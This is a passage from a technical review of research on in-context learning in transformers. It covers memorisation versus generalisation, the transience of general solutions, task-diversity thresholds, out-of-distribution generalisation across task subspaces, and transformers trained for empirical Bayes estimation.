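Elmoznino and colleagues question how much the Bayesian account explains. If the initial prior is left unspecified, a researcher can invent one to fit any result, and they call such explanations "just-so stories". This criticism applies less to Wurgaft and colleagues, who tied the prior to a measured quantity and checked their fits on held-out points. But they also chose the strength of the simplicity bias to match the networks, so the prior is only partly independent of the results it explains.

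### Objections to the model

The measure of complexity is crude. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues put each predictor's code and data into a file, compressed it with four standard programs, and used the smallest compressed size as their estimate. For 4,096 urns with eight colours, the memorising predictor's file holds 32,768 probabilities. Lossless compression keeps every digit of them, although the predictor would need far fewer.

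File size is also a poor guide to what a transformer learns easily. In three of the classification maps, networks trained on few tasks memorised them even though both predictors had similar losses and file sizes. Storing a few items was apparently easier for these networks than learning to copy labels from the sequence. To fit these maps, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. They regard the link between file size and how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn as a crucial limitation, and suggest that measures like the local learning coefficient would be better.

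The restriction to two predictors is another weakness. Very early in training, networks resemble neither, so the model applies only after a minimum number of steps. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues compare four predictors, each of which either memorises or generalises and uses either single symbols or pairs. As the number of chains grows, the generalising predictor based on pairs comes to fit even the training chains better than the memorising one based on single symbols, so better fit alone would explain a shift from that memorising predictor to the generalising one. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a hybrid strategy, which relies on both the context and information stored in the weights, eventually replaces in-context learning. The hybrid shares internal components with in-context learning, so the two are not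 fully separate competitors.

The fitted constants limit what the model explains. Cagnetta and Christensen call the model phenomenological, meaning it describes the networks' behaviour without deriving it from the data. Their own theory derives the behaviour from the data in the case of urns.

The model also keeps $p$ fixed while the network reads a sequence, whereas a fully Bayesian learner would update it. In the earlier example, the training tasks were $w = -1$ and $w = +1$. After 16 outputs of 0.4, the evidence favours the Gaussian prior over the two-task list by about 23,000 to 1. A learner that began 99% sure of the list would end up more than 99% sure of the Gaussian, and would predict well on the new task. After 16 outputs of 1, which fit a training task, the evidence favours the list by only about 7 to 1. A fixed $p$ is therefore a much better approximation on training tasks than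 on new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested their model only on training tasks.

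## Does the general solution survive longer training?

Several of the networks described so far learned a general solution and then lost it, which researchers call *transience*. The three views differ on whether this always happens if training goes on long enough.

Raventós and colleagues claim that above the task-diversity threshold, more training on the same tasks only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reject this claim. In their urn experiments, networks drifted slowly towards the memorising predictor even with many tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen go further and call the loss of the general solution inevitable as the training corpus grows, unless regularisation, a small network or a short training run prevents it.

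Chan and colleagues first observed transience in 2022, according to Wurgaft and colleagues. Singh, Chan and colleagues popularized the term a year later in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their network learned to solve a classification problem by copying labels from the sequence, but lost this ability after enough further training. Later experiments also found transience in Markov chain, regression and urn tasks. All sides accept that it occurs when the number of tasks is moderate, but they disagree about what happens when the number is large.

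### Differences between the experiments

The three groups ran different experiments, which may account for part of the disagreement.

| | Raventós and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Cagnetta and Christensen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Regression | Urns, for the drift result | Urns |
| Network | 4 or 8 layers | 1 layer | 1 layer, with a width chosen for each condition |
| What they increased | Sequences per task | Training steps | Documents in the corpus |
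| Longest training | 2 million steps | 10 million steps | Until the loss on familiar topics stopped improving |
| Learning rate | Fell to zero in the long runs | Lowered gradually in the longest runs | Constant after the first 8 steps |
| Main measure | Distance from each predictor | Relative distance | Loss on old and new topics |

The choice of measure matters more than it may seem. Let $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{mem}}$ be the network's distances from the generalising and memorising predictors, and $d_0$ the distance between those two predictors. The relative distance is then

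$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{gen}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{d_0}\right).$$

Suppose $d_0$ is 1, and a network starts at a distance of 0.5 from the generalising predictor, ridge regression, and 1.4 from the memorising one. Its relative distance is 0.05. With more training, the two distances fall to 0.3 and 1.0, and the relative distance rises to 0.15. The network has moved closer to the generalising predictor, as Raventós and colleagues reported, while its relative distance has shifted towards memorising, as Wurgaft and colleagues reported. This can happen when training removes errors unrelated to either predictor. Both groups could therefore be describing the same behaviour, though they would still disagree about where it leads.

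The learning rate is a less convincing explanation. A rate that falls to zero could stop a network from changing before it begins to memorise, but in Wurgaft and colleagues' runs, gradually lowering the rate helped networks make the predicted switch to memorising. This effect faded in very long runs.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the disagreement either. Cagnetta and Christensen's networks began to specialise at about one training token per parameter of the task list. With 32,768 regression tasks, the list contains about 262,000 hidden weights. The main network of Raventós and colleagues trained on about 2 billion outputs, or 7,800 per hidden weight, and still moved towards ridge regression.

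The choice of network and the speed of learning are more plausible explanations. Raventós and colleagues kept the same network as they added tasks, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen used wider networks when there were more topics. Their theory also concerns how much data a network needs before it can specialise, and they leave the course of training to future work. A network may have enough data to specialise but take an extremely long time to do it.

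Wurgaft and colleagues' log-odds formula allows for such delays. But for any finite list of tasks, memorising still gives a lower loss than the general solution, so the formula implies that the network will switch to memorising after a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of training time.

### Circuits that develop at different speeds

Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization During In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes both the threshold and transience to how fast a network learns the memorising and generalising solutions. They studied a simplified classification problem in which the two solutions competed during training.

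Gibson and colleagues tested this idea on Markov chains with ten symbols, where they could identify the *circuit*, or parts of the network, that carries out each solution. The general circuit is an *induction head*. It finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next, which works for any chain. The memorising circuit averages information about neighbouring pairs of symbols into a summary vector that identifies the chain, and a later layer uses this vector to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. When they replaced one sequence's summary vector with one from another chain, the network made predictions for the other chain.

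The general circuit took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising took longer with more chains. The general circuit therefore formed before memorisation only above a critical number of chains, which Gibson and colleagues estimated at about 94. They trained 64 networks with that number of chains, varying only the random starting weights. Some formed the general circuit early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

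A small early lead can decide the outcome because of how training divides its effort. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions:

$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b .$$

Training increases $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The training signal that reaches circuit $b$ is proportional to $1-\vartheta$, so once $\vartheta$ is 0.9, circuit $b$ gets a tenth of its full signal. Circuit $b$ may then stop developing even if it would eventually have made better predictions.

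Two interventions supported this explanation. When the experimenters slowed the learning of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, the critical number roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving a later layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, the critical number rose tenfold.

The general circuit may not last, even if it forms first. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from its appearance until the training loss fell below that of the best general predictor, which requires some memorising. This delay grew with the number of chains, $K$, roughly as $1/(7{,}000 - K)^2$. By this formula, the delay is 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500, and 2,500 times as long with 6,930 as with 3,500. Gibson and colleagues expect the general solution to last indefinitely above about 7,000 chains.

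Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper limit to memory capacity. Beyond 256 chains, the share that networks memorised fell steadily, on a trend that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the summary vector, up to a point. It fell tenfold when the experimenters removed one layer from the part that retrieves the stored chain. Both estimates of the limit are extrapolations, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the loss was still falling slowly on their longest lists, so networks trained on those lists might eventually memorise them.

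If they are right, the general solution is transient when their network trains on between about 94 and 7,000 chains, and it survives above that only because the network can't store the list of chains. This agrees with Cagnetta and Christensen, who make an exception for networks with too few parameters. It fits less well with the regression results of Raventós and colleagues, where the threshold did not rise in larger networks.

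### Training that can be solved exactly

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated the whole course of training for one layer of linear attention. The model's prediction is linear in its weights, so training separates into independent directions. The position along direction $i$ at time $t$ is

$$z_i(t) = z_i^* + \big(z_i(0) - z_i^*\big)\,e^{-\Lambda_i t},$$

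where $z_i^*$ is its final value and $\Lambda_i$ measures how strongly the data and weight decay together constrain that direction.

In the main example, the model had 110 weights and every training prompt came from a different task. With 10 prompts, the training loss fell close to its minimum while the loss on new prompts rose. With 100 prompts, the loss on new prompts fell steadily. The failure with 10 prompts is ordinary overfitting, not transience, because the model never did well on new tasks. Like other linear attention models, it also can't switch to the memorising predictor later.

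The solution shows that a loss curve can look flat long before training has finished. In a version with 100 weights, 100 prompts and no weight decay, the direction with the smallest $\Lambda_i$, about $10^{-7}$, needs about 10 million units of training time to settle. That is a hundred times as long as Bai and Huang's longest simulations.

### Tasks that change during training

The experiments so far kept the list of training tasks fixed. *Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026) changed the list while an 8-layer transformer trained on the usual regression problem for 524,000 steps. The list had between 2 and 4,096 tasks at any one time.

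In one version, every task moved a little at each step:

$$w \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)w + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\gamma$ sets the speed. The slight shrinkage offsets the added noise, and a further step that occasionally rejects a move keeps each task's distribution exactly Gaussian. A task's correlation with its starting point falls to about 37% after $2/\gamma$ steps, which is 20,000 steps for $\gamma = 0.0001$ and 200 steps for $\gamma = 0.01$. In the other version, each task stayed fixed for a while and then jumped to a new random value, taking up to 1,000 values over the run.

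Both kinds of change lowered the task-diversity threshold, and faster change lowered it more. Networks learned ridge regression from task lists so short that they would have memorised them if the lists had stayed fixed. When there were few tasks and they changed slowly, networks memorised the current list and kept updating what they had memorised for hundreds of thousands of steps. When there were very few tasks and they changed very fast, training became unstable and networks neither memorised the list nor learned ridge regression.

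These results are a problem for theories that treat training as Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in. Over a long enough run, the changing tasks cover the whole Gaussian, so a Bayesian learner should settle on ridge. The networks that kept memorising were evidently responding mostly to recent data. The total number of tasks doesn't explain the results either, because many networks still memorised the current tasks even though they saw more tasks over the run than the threshold for a fixed list.

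Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations that fit the results. One is that a network responds to the number of tasks it has seen recently, which rises as tasks change faster. The other is that training favours stable solutions. Ridge regression works whatever the current tasks are, so each training step reinforces it, while a memorised list of tasks goes out of date and has to be relearned. Large models go through several stages of training on different data, so if training does favour stability, general solutions may last longer in them than experiments with a fixed list of tasks suggest.

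Changing the task list faster increases both the number of different tasks the network has seen recently and the amount it must relearn, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which limits the number of different tasks while the current list keeps changing. The clearest test would use a pool small enough for the network to memorise if it trained on all the tasks at once. If the network learned ridge when it cycled through them instead, the number of tasks could not be the reason.

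### Reading the prior from a network's own predictions

A network's predictions on test sequences give only indirect evidence of its prior. *Predictive Monte Carlo*, which Aswadi, Ma and Wei used on networks with fixed tasks, estimates the prior by having the network generate its own data.

The earlier example of two equally likely urns, one 80% red and one 20% red, shows why this works. As a Bayesian predictor generates more balls, it becomes nearly certain of one urn, and the share of red balls settles near 80% or 20%. Over many runs, each result occurs half the time, which matches the prior.

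For regression, Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues trained networks to output a probability distribution for each $y$, as a mixture of four Gaussians. They drew a random input, sampled an output from the network's prediction, added the pair to the context, and repeated this until they had 64 outputs. An ordinary least-squares fit to these pairs gave the implied hidden weights. They did this 5,000 times for each saved version of a network and compared the resulting set of weight vectors with the current task list and with the Gaussian.

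With 32 tasks, the network's prior closely followed the list for most of training when the tasks were fixed or moved slowly ($\gamma = 0.0001$). At $\gamma = 0.001$ and $0.01$ the prior lay between the list and the Gaussian, and at $0.1$ it closely matched the Gaussian. In a smaller experiment with a single hidden weight that changed over time, the prior sometimes followed the weight and sometimes stayed around zero. This suggests that a network near the threshold can switch back and forth between the two solutions.

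The results for 32 tasks come from one training run per speed. The method assumes that a network's predictions settle as it generates more data, but Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues did not check the conditions that would guarantee this. The method may not work on large language models, since Falck and colleagues found that these models' forecasts drift when the models continue from their own outputs.

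### An experiment to decide between the claims

A decisive experiment would need to distinguish between a network that can't memorise its tasks, one that memorises them slowly, and one that could memorise them but never will. It could use the regression problem with more tasks than the network's threshold. The experimenter would first train a copy of the network to imitate the memorising predictor's outputs. If the copy succeeded, the network would have enough capacity. If it failed, the experimenter would need a larger network, because Cagnetta and Christensen don't claim that a network will memorise more than it can store.

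The experimenter would then continue ordinary training on both the memorising copy and a network that had already learned ridge. Both would get fresh sequences from the same fixed tasks, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The experimenter would track each network's distance from both predictors, its relative distance, and its loss on old and new tasks.

If the ridge network eventually memorised the list, the general solution would be transient in a network above the threshold, contrary to Raventós and colleagues. If it didn't, the run might have been too short, so the experimenter would also need the switching times for shorter lists. If those times grew steadily with the number of tasks, that would suggest the longer list needed only more training. If they shot up as the number of tasks approached a finite limit, even though the network had room to store more, that would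 mean something other than capacity protects the general solution.

The memorising copy provides a test that doesn't require waiting for a switch. If it returned to ridge even though its training loss rose, that would be the strongest evidence for Raventós and colleagues' claim. If both networks kept their starting solutions, the outcome would depend on which solution a network reaches first.

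## How far beyond the training tasks does learning reach?

The threshold experiments drew new tasks from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, so they never tested a network outside the support of the training distribution. To do that, experimenters have to deliberately leave part of the task space out of training.

### How wide the training region must be

Goddard and colleagues trained twelve 10-layer transformers on tasks drawn from spherical caps. Each task was a length-1 vector of 10 hidden weights. The caps ranged from 15° to 180°, measured from centre to edge, so a 90° cap is half the sphere and a 180° cap is all of it. Every training sequence used a new task, so the supply of tasks was effectively unlimited. The researchers then tested each network on tasks at every distance from the centre of its cap, with 50 noise-free examples per prompt.

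Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even 175° from the cap's centre, almost directly opposite it. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

A Bayesian predictor limited to the cap would do much worse than the networks did. With a 120° cap and a task at 175°, the nearest vector it could choose is 55° away, so its mean squared error would be at least 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

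In 10 dimensions, however, the caps that worked leave out very little of the sphere. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. The missing tasks are far from the centre of the cap, but they would be rare even in training on the whole sphere. The result in 3 dimensions is more impressive because the transition still came at about 120°, where the cap covers only 75% of the surface. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the share of the surface covered.

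Depth made no difference either, since networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers all changed at about the same angle. By contrast, the number of tasks needed to reach the task-diversity threshold doubled whenever the dimension doubled. The angle does depend on the problem. It was about 135° for yes-or-no classification, and about 60° or 135° for a small nonlinear function, depending on how the experimenters drew the function's parameters.

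No theory yet predicts these angles, but the training loss may partly explain them. Ten noise-free examples determine ten hidden weights exactly, so knowing the cap can improve only the first few predictions in a sequence. Networks trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares on short prompts. Knowing a wider cap helps less, so ignoring it adds little to the training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off between simplicity and fit would also favour the general rule for wide caps.

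### Spread against number

To compare the effects of the tasks' spread and number, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of every width. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side of the sphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
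| Few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The boundaries between these outcomes run diagonally, so the number of tasks a network needs depends on how widely they are spread. Networks trained on a few tasks from a wide cap failed even on new tasks inside the cap, perhaps because the training tasks covered it too thinly. Networks trained on more tasks from a narrow cap still failed on the far side, as did those given an unlimited supply in the first experiment. A developer who collects many similar tasks may therefore get a network that handles every new task of that kind but fails on anything else.

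### Tasks with zero probability in training

Even a narrow cap contains vectors in ten independent directions, so every task on the sphere is a weighted sum of training tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies training tasks that leave some directions out. These tasks lie in *subspaces*, flat regions through the origin such as lines and planes.

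They analysed a single layer of linear attention, which ignores any direction the training tasks miss, as Lu and colleagues' formula implies. With long prompts, its prediction for an input $x$ approaches

$$\hat y = x^\top P\,w,$$

where $w$ is the new task and $P$ projects it onto the *span* of the training tasks, the set of all their weighted sums.

Suppose each task has three hidden weights. Half the training tasks are random multiples of (1, 0, 0) and half are random multiples of (0, 1, 0), so they lie on two lines that together span a plane. The table gives the estimates after a long prompt with almost no noise. The Bayesian predictor in the last column has a prior that covers only the two lines.

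| New task | Position | Linear attention's estimate | Its mean squared error | Bayesian estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0, 0) | On a training line | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | (3, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | In the plane, off both lines | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 2) | Partly outside the plane | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | (2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 3) | Perpendicular to the plane | (0, 0, 0) | 9 | (0, 0, 0) |

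The task (2, 1, 0) has zero probability in training, yet linear attention solves it. Since linear attention depends only on the tasks' average size in each direction, training on the two lines has the same effect as training on a Gaussian spread over the whole plane. Bayes' rule still holds, but the model's effective prior has wider support than the training distribution.

For (2, 1, 2), the estimate misses the third weight. The mean squared error stays at 4, out of a total variance of 9, however many examples the prompt contains. The outputs vary with the third input, but the model cannot use that information.

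*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* gives the general formula. Suppose the training tasks span $q$ dimensions, and the new tasks come from a $q$-dimensional subspace tilted out of that span by an angle $\theta$, with variance 1 in each of its directions. With long prompts, the error approaches

$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. At $\theta = 0$ only the noise is left, and at 90° the model does no better than predicting zero.

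A 6-layer transformer behaved the same way. Each task had 20 hidden weights, and the training tasks came from two 5-dimensional subspaces. With long prompts, the error was close to zero for every test subspace between the two. For test subspaces tilted out of their span, the error settled at the value given by the formula. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* calls this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small transformer. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) adds support. Its transformers failed on tasks perpendicular to the training tasks, which least squares would have solved.

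Success inside the span also requires enough examples in each prompt. For two 5-dimensional subspaces without noise, Kwon and colleagues guarantee an error below 10% of the output variance if prompts have more than 99 examples in both training and testing. With four such subspaces, the threshold rises to 189. Fewer examples may be enough in either case, but the higher threshold suggests that a wider span requires more of them.

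An ordinary transformer can fail to generalize to the whole space even when its training tasks span it. Goddard and colleagues' narrow caps span the whole space, so linear attention trained on any of them could handle the entire sphere, given long enough prompts. Their transformers did so only when trained on caps of about 120° or more. The span therefore appears to limit how far learning can reach, and how much of it a transformer reaches depends on how the training tasks are spread within it.

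### When more tasks do not help

Real tasks are unlikely to divide neatly into directions that training covers and directions it misses. More often, training tasks will vary a lot in some directions and a little in others. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives the error of linear attention in this case. Part of the error depends on how the test tasks line up with the training tasks:

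$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,K\big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of hidden weights, $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $C_{\text{test}}$ measures how much the test tasks vary in each direction. The matrix $K$ gives each direction a penalty, which is large where the training tasks varied little. $K$ also depends on the number of tasks, the amount of training data and the length of the prompts.

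With plentiful training sequences and unlimited tasks, part of the penalty has a simple form. If the training tasks have variance $c$ in some direction, it is

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{c+\nu}\right)^2,$$

where $\nu$ is an effective noise level that falls as prompts get longer. This is the share of a test task's variance that the model loses by shrinking its estimate towards zero. In the main simulation, prompts had two examples per hidden weight, which makes $\nu$ about 0.5, and $c$ ranged from about 2 down to almost 0. The model therefore loses about 4% of the variance in the strongest direction and 94% in the weakest.

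Adding training tasks steadily lowered the error when the test tasks resembled the training tasks. When the test tasks lay in directions where the training tasks varied little, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. This is probably because a model trained on more tasks uses more directions, and each one adds some estimation noise to every prediction. For a test task in the weakest direction, that noise raises the error, while the model still fails to capture most of the task.

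The measure also predicted the error of a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across many test distributions. The product of $C_{\text{test}}$ and the inverse of the training covariance ignores the amount of data, yet its correlation was 0.96. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from comparing training and test variation direction by direction.

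When there are few training tasks, concentrating them in the directions that matter most can work better than training on the test distribution, because the model learns those directions well instead of learning many badly. The benefit fades as tasks are added, and too much concentration increases the error. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports a related trade-off. Making extreme tasks more common in the training distribution helps the model identify the right task after a shift, but hurts generalisation when training data are limited.

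### How many tasks reveal a shared structure

If all the tasks in a family lie in the same small subspace, a network that learns this subspace needs fewer examples of each new task. In *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, Magen and Vardi (2025) calculated how many training tasks a network needs to learn it. Each of their tasks is to sort points with $d$ coordinates into two clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length $s$ and the noise in every coordinate has variance 1. The centres for all tasks lie in an unknown subspace of $k$ dimensions.

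Ignoring logarithmic factors, linear attention can provably find the subspace from about $dk/s^2$ tasks, with about $d/s^2$ examples of each. A new task then takes about $k/s^4$ examples, which is close to the best possible even for a method that is given the subspace. A method that sees only the new task needs about $d/s^4$. In one experiment, $d$ was 500 and $k$ was 30, so by these bounds a new task takes roughly 17 times fewer examples after training. After training on 20,000 tasks, the model was nearly as accurate as a method that was given the subspace.

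The number of tasks is reasonable, because specifying a $k$-dimensional subspace of $d$ dimensions takes $k(d-k)$ numbers, which is 14,100 in the experiment. If $s$ is fixed, the number of tasks grows in proportion to $d$. Magen and Vardi emphasise that their bounds can be written without $d$, but that form holds $s/\sqrt d$ fixed, so the clusters must move further apart as $d$ grows.

Many families of tasks are not flat subspaces. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a general family by how many representative tasks are needed so that every member is within a distance $r$ of one. If that number grows like $r^{-D}$, the family has *intrinsic dimension* $D$. Halving $r$ then takes $2^D$ times as many representatives, which is 4 times as many when $D = 2$ and about 2 million times as many when $D = 21$.

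One experiment illustrates the benefit of a low-dimensional task family using quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients. One transformer was trained on all such functions, and another only on a two-dimensional family hidden among them. The table compares both networks' errors on new tasks from the hidden family with those of ridge regression on all 21 coefficients.

| Examples in the prompt | Trained on all quadratics | Trained on the hidden family | Ridge regression |
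| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The specialised network was about as accurate with four examples as ridge regression was with 16 to 20. The broadly trained network was much less accurate than ridge regression on the longer prompts, even though its training covered every quadratic function. Training on a family of tasks that includes the new one therefore doesn't guarantee that the network learns the family well.

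Under Shi and colleagues' error bound, the number of training tasks needed grows steeply with the task family's intrinsic dimension. For smooth functions of five inputs, halving the part of the bound that depends on the number of training tasks takes about 700 times as many tasks for a two-dimensional family and about 500,000 times as many for a 21-dimensional one. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so real networks may need far fewer tasks. It applies only to new tasks inside the family.

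### New kinds of function and new combinations

Transformers have done worse when tested on a kind of function absent from training. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers on mixtures of function classes. The networks identified the right class from the prompt with almost no loss of accuracy, and they handled rare members of the classes in the training data. They did poorly on weighted averages of functions from different classes and failed as the tasks moved further from training.

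Kwon and colleagues trained a transformer on multiples of three cosine curves, one curve at a time, and it then handled mixtures of all three. A network trained on only one of the curves did not. One possible reason that training on all three worked for mixtures, despite the failure on averages, is that the three cosines are fixed, so a mixture has only three unknown coefficients and a single linear method can estimate them all. An average of functions from two broad classes has the unknown parameters of both. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) similarly argues that such averages form a new function class and require knowledge beyond that of their parts.

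Networks can also fail when the inputs change but the tasks stay the same. Goddard and colleagues suggest that networks in earlier work failed for this reason, because their training inputs were too uniform. When they drew the inputs from a cap and the tasks from the whole sphere, they again found a transition, at about 105°, though it was less clear than the one for tasks.

A long task may have zero probability even though each of its steps is familiar. Tong and colleagues show that a network can carry out such a task by following a plan whose steps training covered, because it only has to recognise a familiar subtask at each step. Errors add up, so a plan of 20 steps that each go wrong 1% of the time can fail up to 20% of the time. One unfamiliar step can also spoil the result. They take the plan as given and do not explain how a network would find it.

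Tong and colleagues also consider familiar tasks whose instructions are worded in an unfamiliar way, such as "revert" used to mean "reply". If the wording is the same throughout the prompt, its misleading effect stays fixed as evidence from the examples grows, so enough examples can outweigh it. If the wording changes between examples, the misleading effects can accumulate along with the evidence. For the result to hold for a real network, the network must also respond to the new wording much as the idealised predictor in the proof does.

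| What is new about the task | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| A weighted sum of training tasks from several subspaces | Succeeds with long enough prompts |
| A distant task of the same kind | Succeeds if the training tasks were spread widely enough |
| A direction that no training task used | Fails, however many examples the prompt contains |
| A mixture of a few fixed functions | Succeeded when training included each function |
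| A mixture of broad function classes, or a new class | Mostly fails |
| A new sequence of familiar steps | Can succeed with a suitable plan, but errors add up |

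## Networks trained to infer the prior from their input

In most of the experiments so far, each network was trained on many tasks from a single distribution, so it could store what it learned about that distribution in its weights. An insurer working in many countries could not use such a network everywhere, because claim rates follow a different distribution in each country. The insurer would need a network that infers the distribution from the claims in its input, as a statistician does in empirical Bayes.

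### Two levels of random draws

To train such a network, a program draws a task distribution $G$ from a large collection, then draws $n$ rates from $G$ and one Poisson count from each rate. The network estimates all $n$ rates from all $n$ counts, and training reduces the mean squared error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is given counts from a distribution it was not trained on. Researchers call the distributions used in training *training priors*, because someone who knew that the rates came from $G$ would use $G$ as the prior.

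For example, suppose there are only two training priors, and each produces half the sequences. Under the *uniform prior*, every driver makes 2 claims a year on average. Under the *mixed prior*, half the drivers average 1 claim and half average 3. For a driver with 4 claims, the best estimate of that driver's average is 2 under the uniform prior and 2.83 under the mixed prior. The driver's own record hardly helps to choose between the priors, since a count of 4 has a probability of about 9% under both. Based on that record alone, the best estimate is 2.42.

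The other drivers' records show which prior is correct. Both priors imply an average of 2 claims, but the counts have a variance of 2 under the uniform prior and 3 under the mixed one. Each count adds an average of about 0.05 nats of evidence for the correct prior. With 512 counts, the odds in favour of the correct prior usually exceed a million to one, so the best estimate for the driver with 4 claims is almost exactly 2 if the uniform prior is correct and 2.83 if the mixed one is.

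Cannella and colleagues trace this two-level approach, known as "Bayes empirical Bayes", to Deely and Lindley (1981). The exact calculation is difficult when the collection of priors is large. A network does most of the computing once, during training, and can then process each new data set quickly.

### Small transformers against classical estimators

In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) trained transformers with 18 or 24 layers but only about 25,600 weights. The networks were not given the order of the counts because it is irrelevant to this problem. Every training sequence had 512 counts, and in the main runs the rates lay between 0 and 50.

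The training data came from two sources. For *neural priors*, a program passed uniform random numbers through small networks with random weights, mixed the results of four such networks, and scaled them to between 0 and 50. For the *Dirichlet process*, it drew the rates one after another. Rate number $j$ was a new uniform draw with probability $50/(50+j-1)$ and otherwise a copy of an earlier rate, so a sequence of 512 contained about 121 different rates on average.

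Training on both sources reduced accuracy only slightly. On neural priors, networks trained on the mixture had at most 0.013 more regret than networks trained on neural priors alone. Networks trained only on the Dirichlet process had about 0.9 to 1.1 more regret than those trained on the mixture.

Teh and colleagues compared the networks with Robbins's formula, the NPMLE and simpler methods. At the training length of 512, both networks had lower regret than all of these methods on neural priors and on two kinds of prior absent from training. One was the *worst-case prior*, which maximizes the error of an estimator that knows the prior. The other put random weights on a fixed, evenly spaced grid of rates, and there the networks' regret was less than half the NPMLE's.

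The networks' advantage shrank on longer inputs. With 2,048 counts from neural priors, neither network was significantly better than the NPMLE, and the NPMLE beat both on the worst-case prior. The networks outperformed the NPMLE on the grid priors at every length tested.

They were also about a hundred times faster than the NPMLE, because it has to solve a new optimisation problem for each sequence. The NPMLE took 110 seconds to process 192 sequences of 512 counts and 290 seconds for sequences of 2,048.

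Teh and colleagues then applied the same networks to real data without further training. For ice hockey, the networks used each player's goals in one season to predict the next season's. For baseball, they used batters' results from the first fifth of a season, and pitchers' results from the first sixth, to predict the rest of the season. For books, they used word counts from roughly the first 2,000 words of each of about 17,900 books to predict the counts in the remainder. The table shows how much each method reduced the root-mean-square error compared with predicting from each player's or word's own count alone.

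| Data | Robbins's formula | NPMLE | 18-layer network | 24-layer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hockey, all players | −30.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Hockey, defenders | −19.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Baseball, batting | −32.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseball, pitching | −21.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Books | −4.6% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.4% |

Robbins's formula did worse than making no adjustment, which is consistent with its erratic forecasts for high claim counts. The networks' lead over the NPMLE was always less than one percentage point. It was statistically significant for defenders and for both baseball tests, but not for hockey players as a whole. On books, the 18-layer network was significantly worse than the NPMLE by this measure, but Teh and colleagues found that it had the lowest average absolute error of any method. For data like these, speed is a stronger reason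 than accuracy to use a network.

It isn't clear what calculation the networks perform. Teh and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate either Robbins's formula or the NPMLE on counts up to any chosen limit. But when they trained simple decoders to read those methods' intermediate quantities from each layer, the decoders recovered them less and less well in deeper layers. The networks may use a different method, or they may store the same quantities in a form the decoders couldn't read.

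### A simple recipe that covers every prior

These results don't explain why training on one artificial collection of priors should prepare a network for others. Cannella and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, proved that a very simple collection is enough. Suppose all rates lie between 0 and a known limit $A$. To make a training prior, the program takes these steps:

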